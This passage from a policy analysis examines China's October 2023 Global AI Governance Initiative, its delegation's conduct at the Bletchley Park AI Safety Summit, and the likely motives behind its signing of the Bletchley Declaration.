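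The ninth proposal extends the principle to international rule-making. Countries should proceed by consensus, take a "gradual approach" and fully respect differences in national policy. This is a reasonable way to agree on privacy standards but suits an emergency much less well, because any government that disliked a common limit could withhold its consent, and the proposal makes no exception for dangers that cross borders. The pause letter's signatories, by contrast, had wanted governments to step in quickly.

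### Equal rights and the complaint about containment

The fourth proposal begins with the claim that all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", have "equal rights to develop and use AI". In Chinese diplomacy "social system" usually refers to the difference between socialism and capitalism, so the phrase protects China as well as small, poor states. An equal right to develop AI could coexist with an equal limit on developing it, but the Initiative contains no such limit. The closest it comes is in the first proposal, which makes the security of society a "premise" of AI development, and that phrase too comes from the 2019 principles.

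The Initiative then opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Diplomats at the UN use "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions and similar steps that a state takes without the Security Council's authority. The Initiative names no country, but The Diplomat takes the passage as an implicit critique of American export controls, and no other target fits as well. The English text is again milder than the Chinese, which calls both the obstruction and the disruption "malicious" (恶意). China's English-language statements of 2022 and July 2023 had kept that word.

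The United States also cited AI's dangers to justify the controls. The Diplomat reports that Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced new restrictions with a warning that AI could do "tremendous and profound harm" in the wrong hands and the wrong militaries. Washington saw keeping advanced chips from China as a way to make AI safer, while Beijing saw the same policy as preventing the cooperation on which safety depended. Each government could therefore speak sincerely of AI's dangers and conclude that the other should change its position.

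### "Safety" and "security"

Huang noticed that the official English version uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", though both words translate anquan. Huang suggests that this change, together with a move away from ethical language, could mean China was shifting toward more pragmatic policy concerns.

The observation is correct. Neither "safe" nor "safety" occurs in the English version, although Zhang had called safety a bottom line in July and the 2022 position paper had asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, controllable". The inference is weaker, because official English had already varied for two years. The 2021 military paper used "security, reliability and manageability", and the English text of Xi's August speech to BRICS used "secure". The English wording still varied after the Initiative. In November 2023 Li Shulei, the Communist Party's publicity chief,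 apparently listed the same four qualities as the Initiative, and The Diplomat translated them as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The retreat from ethics was also partial, since the eighth proposal opens with "We should put ethics first".

The translators rendered 社会安全, the security of society, as "social security", which to most English readers means pensions and benefits, so they may not have been thinking of the Western debate at all.

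In the Chinese version, anquan occurs six times but describes a quality of AI technology only once. Its other uses refer to security among nations, the pairing of security with development, society, data, and the work of a future UN institution. The fifth proposal is more informative about the safety of AI systems than this count, although the word does not appear in it.

### A security agenda or a case against export controls

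The Initiative as a whole might be a security agenda on which other governments could cooperate, or a case against export controls put in the language of safety. Huang sees elements of both. In Huang's account, China cared most about access to AI and sovereignty, but made security a third priority. Huang argues that democracies could work with China on shared dangers, including those from frontier models, much as they have on climate change and nuclear weapons. Huang writes that the Initiative also served to fight back against American restrictions.

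The human-control clause dates from 2021 and other phrases from 2019, which counts against the more cynical view that Beijing invented the safety language as cover for its complaint about the chip controls of October 2022. The proposals on bias and privacy also do not help its case against the controls. Most usefully for a foreign negotiator, the text does not make testing or the exchange of information conditional on lifting the controls, so a government could take up the fifth proposal and ignore the fourth.

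The Global AI Governance Initiative is most definite, however, about what other countries should stop doing. It uses "oppose" in four sentences, one about interference, one about data theft and two about obstructing other countries' AI. None of the four is about building systems that nobody can control. Compared with earlier Chinese papers, its warnings about dangerous technology are shorter and its complaint about technology barriers is longer, which is hard to explain if fear of AI was the main motive.

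Their call to release AI "under open-source terms" is harder to interpret. A developer who publishes a model this way lets anyone download, run and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and cannot recall it. The third proposal implies a fear of terrorists with powerful models. A government with that fear would want to at least consider keeping the most dangerous models closed, but the drafters allow no exception. Supporters of open release reply that it lets outsiders find faults and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, so the call does not prove indifference to risk. It also strongly favors the interests of a country that was behind and wanted access. Huang's editor called it "particularly awkward", because the Cyberspace Administration had recently banned Hugging Face, an American website where developers share open models.

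In the eleventh proposal, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about creating an international body to govern AI. This went further than Zhang had in July, when he backed only a coordinating role for the UN. It also matched China's broader position on world affairs. In August, Xi had told BRICS that the strongest should not dictate international rules. In September, according to Business Report's *China issues proposal on reform and development of global governance* (2023), the Foreign Ministry called for an international system with the UN at its core. China's submission for the Global Digital Compact gives the UN the "leading role" in digital rule-making.

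Anyone who believed that AI endangered all of humanity would have good reason to want a body open to all countries, as Guterres did. A government shut out of the G7 would also want one because, as Huang points out, developing countries have far more influence at the UN than in the G7 or the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. China's support for a UN body therefore doesn't show which motive was stronger. The institution's proposed role is slightly better evidence. It was meant to "coordinate efforts" on AI development, security and governance. The Initiative gave it no power to inspect a laboratory or halt a project, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency, Guterres's possible model, has inspectors.

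The wording best supports a mixed account, in which Beijing put access to technology and a say over the rules first but was also willing to discuss testing and control. Whether other countries would support the initiative depended partly on the fact that China had proposed it. The Diplomat found the early signs hopeful but thought China's branding might do more harm than good, because Washington and its allies had been reluctant to endorse earlier Chinese global initiatives for fear of seeming to back a China-led order.

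## China's attendance and remarks at Bletchley Park

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, a Chinese vice minister presented it at Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China had written the Initiative on its own terms, but at the summit its officials had to respond to an agenda set by Britain, which focused on frontier AI and its most serious risks.

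### The invitation and the delegation

Britain invited China to the summit during a row about spying. In September 2023, weeks after James Cleverly became the first British Foreign Secretary in five years to visit China, news broke of the arrest of a researcher suspected of spying for Beijing. He insisted he was innocent. The Independent reported that Downing Street would not say whether the invitation extended to Xi. Sunak's spokesman said each country would decide whom to send.

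Many people objected to China's invitation, including some in Sunak's own Conservative Party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, quotes her argument that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve every leading AI power. Truss's doubt that China would keep its word and Sunak's case for talking to it could both be right. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later called the invitation politically difficult but correct.

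Beijing disliked the terms of its invitation. In an editorial on 18 September, China Daily (2023) complained that Britain meant to admit China only "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. It said it would be "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait for "like-minded" countries to make decisions, blamed Washington, and demanded full participation. Just before the summit, Global Times (2023) cited Chinese observers who took the invitation as proof that China was indispensable but thought the agenda "tinted with exclusiveness". China accepted about a week before the opening and got something fairly close to the partial attendance that China Daily had ridiculed.

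Beijing accepted a slight in order to attend, which makes its attendance somewhat better evidence than it first appears. It also attended two weeks after Washington tightened the chip controls, so the dispute over containment did not stop it from discussing frontier AI at a Western-led meeting. This is limited evidence of the third mark of acceptance, putting the threat above rivalry. But Beijing may have accepted the slight because it feared AI or because it feared that others would write the rules without it. The Chinese press complained about others writing the rules without China.

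The delegate, Wu Zhaohui, was vice minister of science and technology and belonged to the ministry's Party leadership group. That summer he had told an AI conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. His ministry was behind the human-control clause. He ranked below the American delegates, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and, on the second day, Vice President Kamala Harris. A vice minister could deliver an agreed position but probably had little room to negotiate beyond it.

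Foreign Ministry officials also attended. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, lists the Chinese attendees from outside government as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Britain gave Zeng Yi, the academy scientist who had spoken of extinction at the Security Council in July, the chair of the roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI, one of the summit's most alarming subjects. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he said that every country should have something like an AI safety institute and that the institutes should form a network. Nobody in the Chinese government publicly took up the proposal at the summit.

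### What Wu said

Wu spoke at the opening plenary alongside Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Reporters quoted him from the official English interpretation. Their reports together give a fairly full account of his remarks but differ in small ways. In one, Wu offers to help build a mechanism with "global participation", and in another, "broad participation".

Wu began with the technology's defects, saying that AI is "uncertain, unexplainable and lacks transparency" and brings risks in "ethics, safety, privacy and fairness" (Chan and Lawless, *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence*, 2023). According to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, he called for testing based on levels of risk and for the use of AI technology to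 prevent AI risks, and said, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control." Reuters reported that day that he also offered to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) adds that he wanted a governance framework based on wide consensus and used Xi's phrase about a community with a shared future for mankind.

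The rest of the speech was about access to AI. Wu said countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", asked for global cooperation to share knowledge about AI, and called for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms. According to Concordia AI's summary, he also wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice.

Nearly all of this came from the Initiative, including the sentence on human control. RTHK quoted Wu as promising AI development "on the condition of ensuring social security", a mistranslation that also appears in the Initiative's official English version. Whoever prepared the interpretation evidently had that text at hand. Wu's remark on human control therefore shows that Beijing was willing to repeat its established position before a Western audience, and is not a separate sign of alarm prompted by the summit.

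The Initiative had referred to unpredictable risks without identifying them, and in July Zhang Jun had attributed much of the danger to terrorists and other bad users. By describing AI as unexplainable, Wu located part of the danger in the technology itself, as people worried about loss of control do. But he went on to name mostly everyday harms. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, summarise him as calling for collaboration against possible unintended harms of frontier models, though their word "frontier" does not occur in the passages that reporters quoted. Those passages also do not mention extinction, catastrophe or the stop button that Zhang had requested.

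Wu seems to have been gentler about the United States than Zhang was. The Initiative explicitly opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures, but no reporter quoted Wu on either. He affirmed the equal right to AI and left the accusation implicit, perhaps out of courtesy to Raimondo, who was beside him and whose department writes the export controls. She said from the same stage that "even as nations compete vigorously" they must look for global solutions to global problems, which nearly defines the third mark.

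Wu's call for open release took one side of a debate among the summit's participants. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the American company Inflection AI, told reporters that there had been significant disagreements in the closed sessions between northern and southern countries and between supporters and critics of open source. The British chair's summary also records a debate on the question.

### How Chinese media reported it

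Chinese state media gave a different account of the summit from the British one. In *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England*, published on the opening day, Xing (2023) cited a China Central Television report that Wu would explain the importance of the Initiative and reflect the Global South's concerns about AI.

*China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023), the English version of a report by the state news agency Xinhua, covers the Initiative, a larger role for developing countries, and "equal importance to development and security". It includes the statement that AI governance has a bearing on "the fate of all of humanity", a graver and more accurate translation than the Initiative's official English. It doesn't mention the Bletchley Declaration or China's agreement to it. It also leaves out Wu's description of AI as unexplainable, the line on human control,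 and the appeals for open source and for equal rights to AI. Since Xinhua left out the sharper points on both safety and development, it is hard to argue that it suppressed only the safety message.

Chinese readers could learn about the signature elsewhere. Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI declaration"), on the Chinese-language website of Global Times, republished a report by the Shanghai outlet The Paper that mentioned China's signature in the headline. It opened by saying that 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk (灾难性风险) to humanity. It then described fears that future models might threaten human survival, and reported that two well-known Chinese scientists had just signed a warning about this threat. It also quoted Xinhua's Chinese account of the delegation's remarks, which closely matches the English one.

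Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), written for foreign readers, also reported the signing and the "catastrophic risk to humanity". In China Daily, Gale and Xing's *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (2023) reported that every nation present had signed. Both papers relied on British sources for the signing, the Guardian in one case and Donelan's department in the other, rather than on a Chinese official. A few days later, the China Daily editorial *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023) said that the Declaration resembled the Initiative in spirit, citing a sentence about using AI "for good and for all". It listed the common enemies of the age as sectarian violence, white supremacists and right-wing forces.

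China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, wrote about the summit in The Times on 11 November. His article, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduced as *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), covers all eleven proposals of the Initiative but never mentions the Declaration. From the proposal on testing, Zheng kept the assessment system and the goal of AI that people can review and trace, but dropped the clause on human control. That clause would have been his easiest point of agreement with British readers a week after Bletchley.

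| Account | China's agreement to the Declaration | "Catastrophic" risk | More say for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 2 November | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Huanqiu, from The Paper (Chinese) | In the headline | Yes | Yes |
| Global Times, 2 November | In the headline | Yes | Yes |
| Gale and Xing, China Daily | Implied: all present signed | No | Yes |
| China Daily editorial, 6 November | Names the text, not China's agreement | No | No |
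| Ambassador Zheng, 11 November | Not mentioned | No | Yes |

None of the six carried Wu's sentence about human control, which RTHK had put in its headline. The writers' different purposes explain the pattern better than secrecy does, since Global Times said that the science ministry had posted Wu's speech on its website. Newspapers reported the summit's news, including its alarming parts, while Xinhua and the ambassador, who were presenting China's position, used the summit to promote the Initiative. Beijing was willing to let its public read that AI might be catastrophic, but it made little effort to tell them so itself. A government that wanted them to accept exceptional measures would probably have made that effort.

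### The second day

On 2 November, Sunak announced an agreement on testing new AI models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, along with ten companies, none of them Chinese. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to share results where safe and to work towards common standards. The agreement was the closest thing to a check on development to come out of Bletchley, but it had no legal force and set no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

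Accounts conflict on whether China took part in the summit's second day. On that Thursday, Reuters reported that the day's talks had not included Chinese representatives. The next day, China's science ministry said that Wu had been there. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, he had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Hall and Ray also write that he attended closed-door meetings of government leaders that day. Horsfall writes that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks.

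Wu had probably not gone home, but it is unclear whether he was in the room for the testing plan. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said on the Wednesday that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the follow-up summit in May 2024 used the same invitation list as Bletchley, with China invited only to the ministerial meeting. Wu may have sat with the digital ministers, whom the British summary mentions in connection with a scientific report, while Sunak met a smaller group of leaders and companies. That would reconcile the accounts, but it is a guess and does not fit Hall and Ray's description very well.

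Britain therefore probably excluded China deliberately from the session that produced the plan, but it is unclear whether anyone offered China the plan and China refused. Reuters wrote that China "did not agree to the proposal", which suggests an offer. The Chinese ministry declined to answer when asked why, and it referred questions about Wu's absence from the public events to the British. The British government would not discuss individual countries. When asked why he had excluded China, Sunak said only that he had achieved the outcome he wanted.

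Seventeen other countries that agreed the Declaration, including Brazil and India, are also missing from the testing statement, so absence alone did not indicate hostility. Many of those countries had no frontier developer to test. That cannot explain China's absence, since Global Times, citing a brokerage's estimate, reported that the country had at least 130 large language models, about 40 per cent of the world total. The wording of the British documents suggests a political reason. The testing statement refers to cooperation with governments that have "aligned interests", and the chair's summary says that the participants acted in recognition of their "existing close partnership".

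China's absence from the plan is therefore poor evidence that Beijing rejected limits on AI. Wu had asked for testing by risk level only the day before, though nobody knows whether he would have let foreign evaluators examine a Chinese model. The exclusion also gave Beijing an argument, because leaving the second-largest AI power out of the testing arrangements was hard to justify on safety grounds if AI endangered everyone, although sharing test results about cyberweapons with a rival has obvious dangers too. Qin An, a Chinese security specialist, told Global Times that the like-minded countries were forming a "small circle" against China.

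The British hosts did not consistently put the common danger above rivalry either. In a talk in Washington on 13 November, transcribed in Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), Donelan said that Britain and the United States have "a responsibility to compete with China", but also that she was "quite taken aback" by how willing the Chinese had been to attend, sign and engage. She had organised the summit and would not admit to any failure in it, so her praise calls for some caution. Still, she had watched Wu's delegation at work, and she spoke so openly of competing with China that she had no obvious wish to flatter it.

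### The report on the science

China did have a part in the summit's other main product, a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all countries in attendance welcomed the report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, with an advisory panel representing the participating countries, so China could expect a seat. The summary also names China's Initiative among other international efforts, a small success for Wu's promotion of it.

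Welcoming a report commits a government to almost nothing. Britain wrote the summary in its own name, without needing anyone's signature, so its statement that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing" cannot be attributed to Wu. China's lack of public objection to the choice of Bengio is more informative, because he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and a government determined to keep loss of control off the international agenda would have had reason to object to him.

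The report suited Beijing's position better than the testing plan did. Every country present could take part, scientists would judge how large the danger was, and no one had to give outsiders access to a laboratory. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the report could play a role like that of the UN's climate science panel. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he credited Britain with creating a forum that would continue to include China, instead of another version of the G7.

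### Drexel and Trager on what it meant

Trager and Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, disagreed about the prospects. Henshall (2023) interviewed both for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* as the summit ended.

Drexel thought Wu's polite speech alluded to China's dispute with Washington. He noted that China benefits from the open release of AI models, a practice some people in the West were starting to question, and he read the line about every nation's right to AI as a reference to the chip controls. The Initiative's fourth proposal supports this reading because it links the two subjects. He thought cooperation was unlikely anyway, since the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China.

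Trager answered that rivals can cooperate on a shared interest without mending their relations. He cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the United States and the Soviet Union worked to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, though he said no one would call their relations good. Drexel replied that American diplomats had tried to keep common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the rivalry, and felt that China "chronically subordinates" them to its contest with the United States. He described this as the American perception, and a Chinese diplomat could say something similar about export controls.

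Trager's example refutes the claim that hostile powers can never agree on safety, and Sears counted proliferation among the cases where they did. But it is less useful for predicting what China would accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the two superpowers' lead by letting them keep their weapons while most other countries gave up the option of building any. Wu was asking for nearly the reverse, an equal right to the technology and its open release to everyone. Another part of the treaty is a closer parallel. It affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy alongside international inspection. A similar bargain for AI would give Beijing the access it wanted in exchange for inspections, which Wu did not offer.

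Drexel thought that the chip controls might lead China to favour strict international safety rules. If its leaders concluded that they could not keep pace with the United States, he said, they might see such rules as a way to slow the Americans down. China would then be seeking real limits on frontier AI for reasons that had little to do with a threat to humanity.

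## What China agreed to in the Declaration, and why it may have signed

The Declaration includes a warning of catastrophe that the Chinese government had left out of its own Initiative two weeks earlier. It also lacks most of the demands that Chinese officials had been making since July. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the agreed text followed by a list of the countries represented, with no signatures. "Signing" here therefore means that a government allowed its country to be listed under the text.

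The table compares it with the Initiative, in the official English of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Matter | The Initiative, 18 October | The Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "Unpredictable risks", with no mention of catastrophe | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Loss of control | Developers should keep AI under human control; no account of how control might fail | "Unintended issues of control"; no rule that AI must stay under control |
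| Human rights | "Rights and interests of humanity" | Support for protecting "human rights and fundamental freedoms" |
| Sovereignty or national circumstances | Suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and laws | Policies may differ with "national circumstances"; nothing on sovereignty |
| Developing countries | Equal rights to AI, a greater voice, assistance | Help with building capacity; a "development gap" to address |
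| Export restrictions | Opposition to supply barriers and "unilateral coercive measures" | Nothing |
| Duties of developers | Make AI easier to explain and predict; keep it under control | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety at the frontier, through testing and evaluation |
| Where governance should happen | Talks within the UN on a new institution | "Existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including more summits |

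### What China accepted

The Declaration's sentence on catastrophe is its largest addition to what the Initiative says. The governments recognised a potential for serious and even catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They said that better understanding of such risks was especially urgent, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, neither of which the Initiative mentions.

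This goes further than either Zhang's speech in July or the Initiative towards the second mark of acceptance, naming catastrophe or loss of control as the danger. It goes much less far towards the first. The Declaration does not contain the words "humanity", "extinction" or "existential". Global Times and Huanqiu both told readers that the governments had recognised a catastrophic risk to humanity, but the governments had not specified who would suffer the catastrophe. A cyberattack that shut down one country's hospitals would fit their wording. So even at face value, China accepted a weaker claim than the one-sentence statement on extinction that scientists and company heads had signed that May.

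The governments also agreed that substantial risks could come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want, and the best-known argument about loss of control starts from a failure of alignment. The Initiative tells developers to keep AI under human control without describing how control might fail. The Declaration describes one way it might fail and gives part of the reason, which is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, but it does not say that AI must remain under human control.

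Chinese readers could take the clause to mean something much milder. An article in Huanqiu after the summit shortened it to 无意识控制, roughly "unintentional control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave the paper the example of hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data produces falsehoods that people believe. That is a real fault, but it does not involve a model escaping human control. Huanqiu asked in its headline whether the Declaration could prevent an "AI mutiny" (智能叛变), so its reporters had evidently met the more dramatic reading too. Yao spoke as a scholar, and the remark does not show how officials understood the clause.

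The Declaration's references to human rights may have been a smaller concession than they appear. The Initiative does not use the term, but Huang notes that China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics had already discussed human rights and basic freedoms. The Declaration also does not mention practices, such as police surveillance, that would have made these references uncomfortable for Beijing.

### What China went without

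The Declaration does not use the word "sovereignty", or the word "oppose", which recurs in the Initiative. It twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government free to write its own rules at home. That protects Beijing's domestic controls but, unlike the Initiative's second proposal, would not oblige foreign suppliers to obey Chinese law or stay out of Chinese politics.

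The Declaration arguably goes against China's position on exclusive groups. The governments promised to support a network of scientific research that would include "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". Plurilateral collaboration takes place within a limited set of countries, such as the G7. China thus signed a text that allows for the kind of group its diplomats had been calling an exclusive club, though they could at least point out that the text uses the word "inclusive" six times.

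The Declaration mentions the United Nations once, in the name of its Sustainable Development Goals. It uses variants of "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" five times to describe where governance should happen. This wording is broad enough to cover the UN, the G7, Britain's own summits and the Chinese Initiative, which the hosts named only in their separate summary. Zeng Yi, who was present when governments agreed the Declaration, told Huanqiu that the summit had not been a purely Western meeting, but that only the UN was really suited to inclusive governance of AI. He hoped that 40 or more countries would come to the next summit.

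The Declaration does not address chips, open-source release or an equal right to AI, though Wu had raised the last two from the stage that day. Beijing still agreed to its description of a common problem, without attaching a complaint about export controls. This is a small exception to the habit that American diplomats had complained about to Drexel. It is also slight evidence of the third mark, putting the threat above rivalry, and would be stronger evidence if agreeing had required China to give up much.

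### Why agreement cost so little

The Declaration uses verbs such as "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage". The governments that signed it promised no money and set no date except for another meeting in 2024. On frontier risks, they resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide when action is appropriate. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments and thought this was to be expected of a compromise between rivals with conflicting aims and legal systems.

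Several clauses particularly suited China. The governments recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which fits Beijing's formula of equal emphasis on development and security. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, a version of something Wu had requested. The strongest duties fell on developers at the frontier, which the text defines by comparison with "today's most advanced models". In November 2023, those duties fell mainly on American companies. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes beat ErnieBot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, even in Chinese.

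Participants at Bletchley also discussed more demanding measures, which the UK government listed in its summary as matters for later summits. Governments might presume that powerful models are dangerous until someone proves them safe, test models while developers are still training them, or require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The Declaration contains none of these measures. If it had included any of them, China's signature would have been far more informative about its position.

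Even the warning of catastrophe may have been one of the easier parts of the Declaration for China to accept. Hall and Ray suggest in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that vague long-term risks may unite governments more readily than present disputes, such as those over election disinformation. A government can agree that a future disaster would be bad without admitting to anything. A clause against AI surveillance would have been harder for China to accept, because the Chinese state was already using AI for surveillance.

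Refusing to sign would have left China isolated, since all the other countries attending agreed to the Declaration, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It would also have helped those who, like Liz Truss, had wanted to keep China out of the summit.

### Explanations for the signature

Some observers welcomed China's signature but said little about its motive. Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, reported that it was the first international agreement China and the US had both signed since one on Arctic fishing in 2018. Concordia AI saw it as a sign that China wanted to engage globally on AI. Sunak called it "a good start". Analysts have proposed at least four reasons why China might want to engage.

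China may have signed because it feared a catastrophe. If so, we would expect officials to repeat the warning when nobody required it, or to spend money because of it. They seldom repeated it unprompted. Ten days after the agreement, Ambassador Zheng (2023) called AI a "double-edged sword" in *We will work with global community on AI*, but gave more space to China's 4,300 AI companies and three million 5G base stations than to any danger.

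Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, later offered better testimony. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) described two levels of Chinese concern, present applications and future risks, and listed the signature under future risks. Fu also recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stayed at odds, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". But in the same speech Fu named geopolitical interference as a third level of concern about AI safety, and blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology. Fu seems to have held both the fear and the grievance for years, which fits a mixed reading of Chinese policy generally. The speech is weak evidence of why the government signed in 2023, because it came fifteen months later and defended China's record to a foreign audience.

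Evidence of concrete action by Beijing also came late. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) thought a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a particularly strong signal. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China launched a body in February 2025 that it describes as such a counterpart. The launch is much better evidence of what Beijing thought by then than of what it thought at Bletchley.

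Citing Chinese officials' repeated worries about exclusion, Sheehan argues that signing let China keep its place in international rule-making, whether or not its leaders shared the fear of AI. China's conduct fits this explanation. The Chinese press had protested at the prospect of partial admission, but Wu came despite the poor terms. China also showed more interest in the forum than in the text. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation praised the summit as an important platform for dialogue, but does not mention the Declaration. Eto (2023), in *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, thinks Xi's government probably sees making AI rules as a competition, which would give it a reason to attend.

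China's response to the next summit, in Seoul, also suggests that alarm about AI was not its only reason for signing at Bletchley. Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, says that Beijing did not endorse the Seoul declaration because it believed the framework excluded its own views and those of developing countries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Still, if China had signed at Bletchley purely out of alarm, it would have had much the same reason to endorse a safety text six months later.

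This explanation doesn't rule out real fear of AI. A frightened government would also want to take part, and would be just as angry about being left out.

Drexel suggested to Henshall that joining discussions of AI safety might at least give China time to work on its own AI. Drexel was speaking about such discussions in general, prompted by a paper on extreme risks that several Chinese scholars had just co-written, and also raised official concern as a possible motive. China was behind in AI, so it did have a reason to want time.

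The Declaration gave China no way to buy time. It contained no pause and no ceiling on capability, so it slowed no American laboratory, and it did not loosen the chip controls. A government trying to buy time would probably have pressed for limits that hurt the leading country most. In July Zhang had asked leading companies to avoid developing technologies with serious consequences, which is weak evidence of such a strategy, but in October and November Beijing asked for equal access and open-source release. Those measures help a country catch up by giving it the leader's technology, without requiring the leader to stop. China may have hoped that the wider dialogue would buy time, but that hope poorly explains why it signed the Declaration.

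China may have signed to strengthen its standing among developing countries. Eto thinks China benefits from keeping its position as a developing country and setting itself apart from other industrialised nations. In Global Times, the legal scholar Li Zonghui said that China could represent the Global South by taking part in global AI regulation. If this was the aim, we would expect China to have publicised its signature to poorer countries and pushed for texts that serve them.

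There is plenty of evidence that China has sought developing countries' support on AI. *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), a statement by China's delegation to the OPCW, the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, describes a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that 143 states co-sponsored at the UN in July 2024. Kong adds that China joined 60 other countries in signing the 2025 Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign. But the delegation traced the UN resolution to the Initiative, which Chinese officials had been promoting to these governments all along. The Declaration included neither an equal right to AI nor a central role for the UN, so it did little to promote China's case. The desire for standing among developing countries therefore explains Wu's speech better than it explains his government's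 signature, although refusing a text that Kenya and Nigeria had accepted would have looked bad. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, finds that developing countries have yet to explicitly endorse Beijing's diplomatic push, but the campaign's results do not settle the motive either way.

The timing suggests that China may also have wanted to avoid a dispute at Bletchley over a non-binding text, because Xi was expected to meet President Biden later that month. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre told Sim that AI regulation was "low-hanging fruit" for the two leaders. Eto reports that the two countries agreed to official talks on AI at that meeting, on 15 November.

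China's wish for a say in international AI governance is the reason with the most evidence, most of it from before or during the summit. It may not have been anyone's only reason. The science ministry may have sent Wu partly because its experts were worried, while the Foreign Ministry approved the trip to gain influence. The public record doesn't contain enough evidence to distinguish these motives.

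### What the signature can show about belief

China's signature is evidence that its government believed the warning only to the extent that belief made signing more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a believing government would have signed the Declaration 95 times in 100, and an unbelieving one 80 times in 100 because signing committed it to so little. Someone who began with even odds that Beijing believed the warning should then raise their estimate to about 54 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). A refusal would have been much stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 20 per cent (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20)).

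China's signature would have been stronger evidence of belief if the Declaration had demanded more. Had the text required governments to stop training AI systems above some threshold of capability, a government that believed AI threatened all humanity might have had a 60 per cent chance of signing, and one that did not might have had a 20 per cent chance. A signature would then have raised the probability that China believed it from 50 to 75 per cent. All these numbers are debatable, but the conclusion that China's actual signature is weak evidence of belief depends only on the two kinds of government being about equally likely to sign the Declaration as written.

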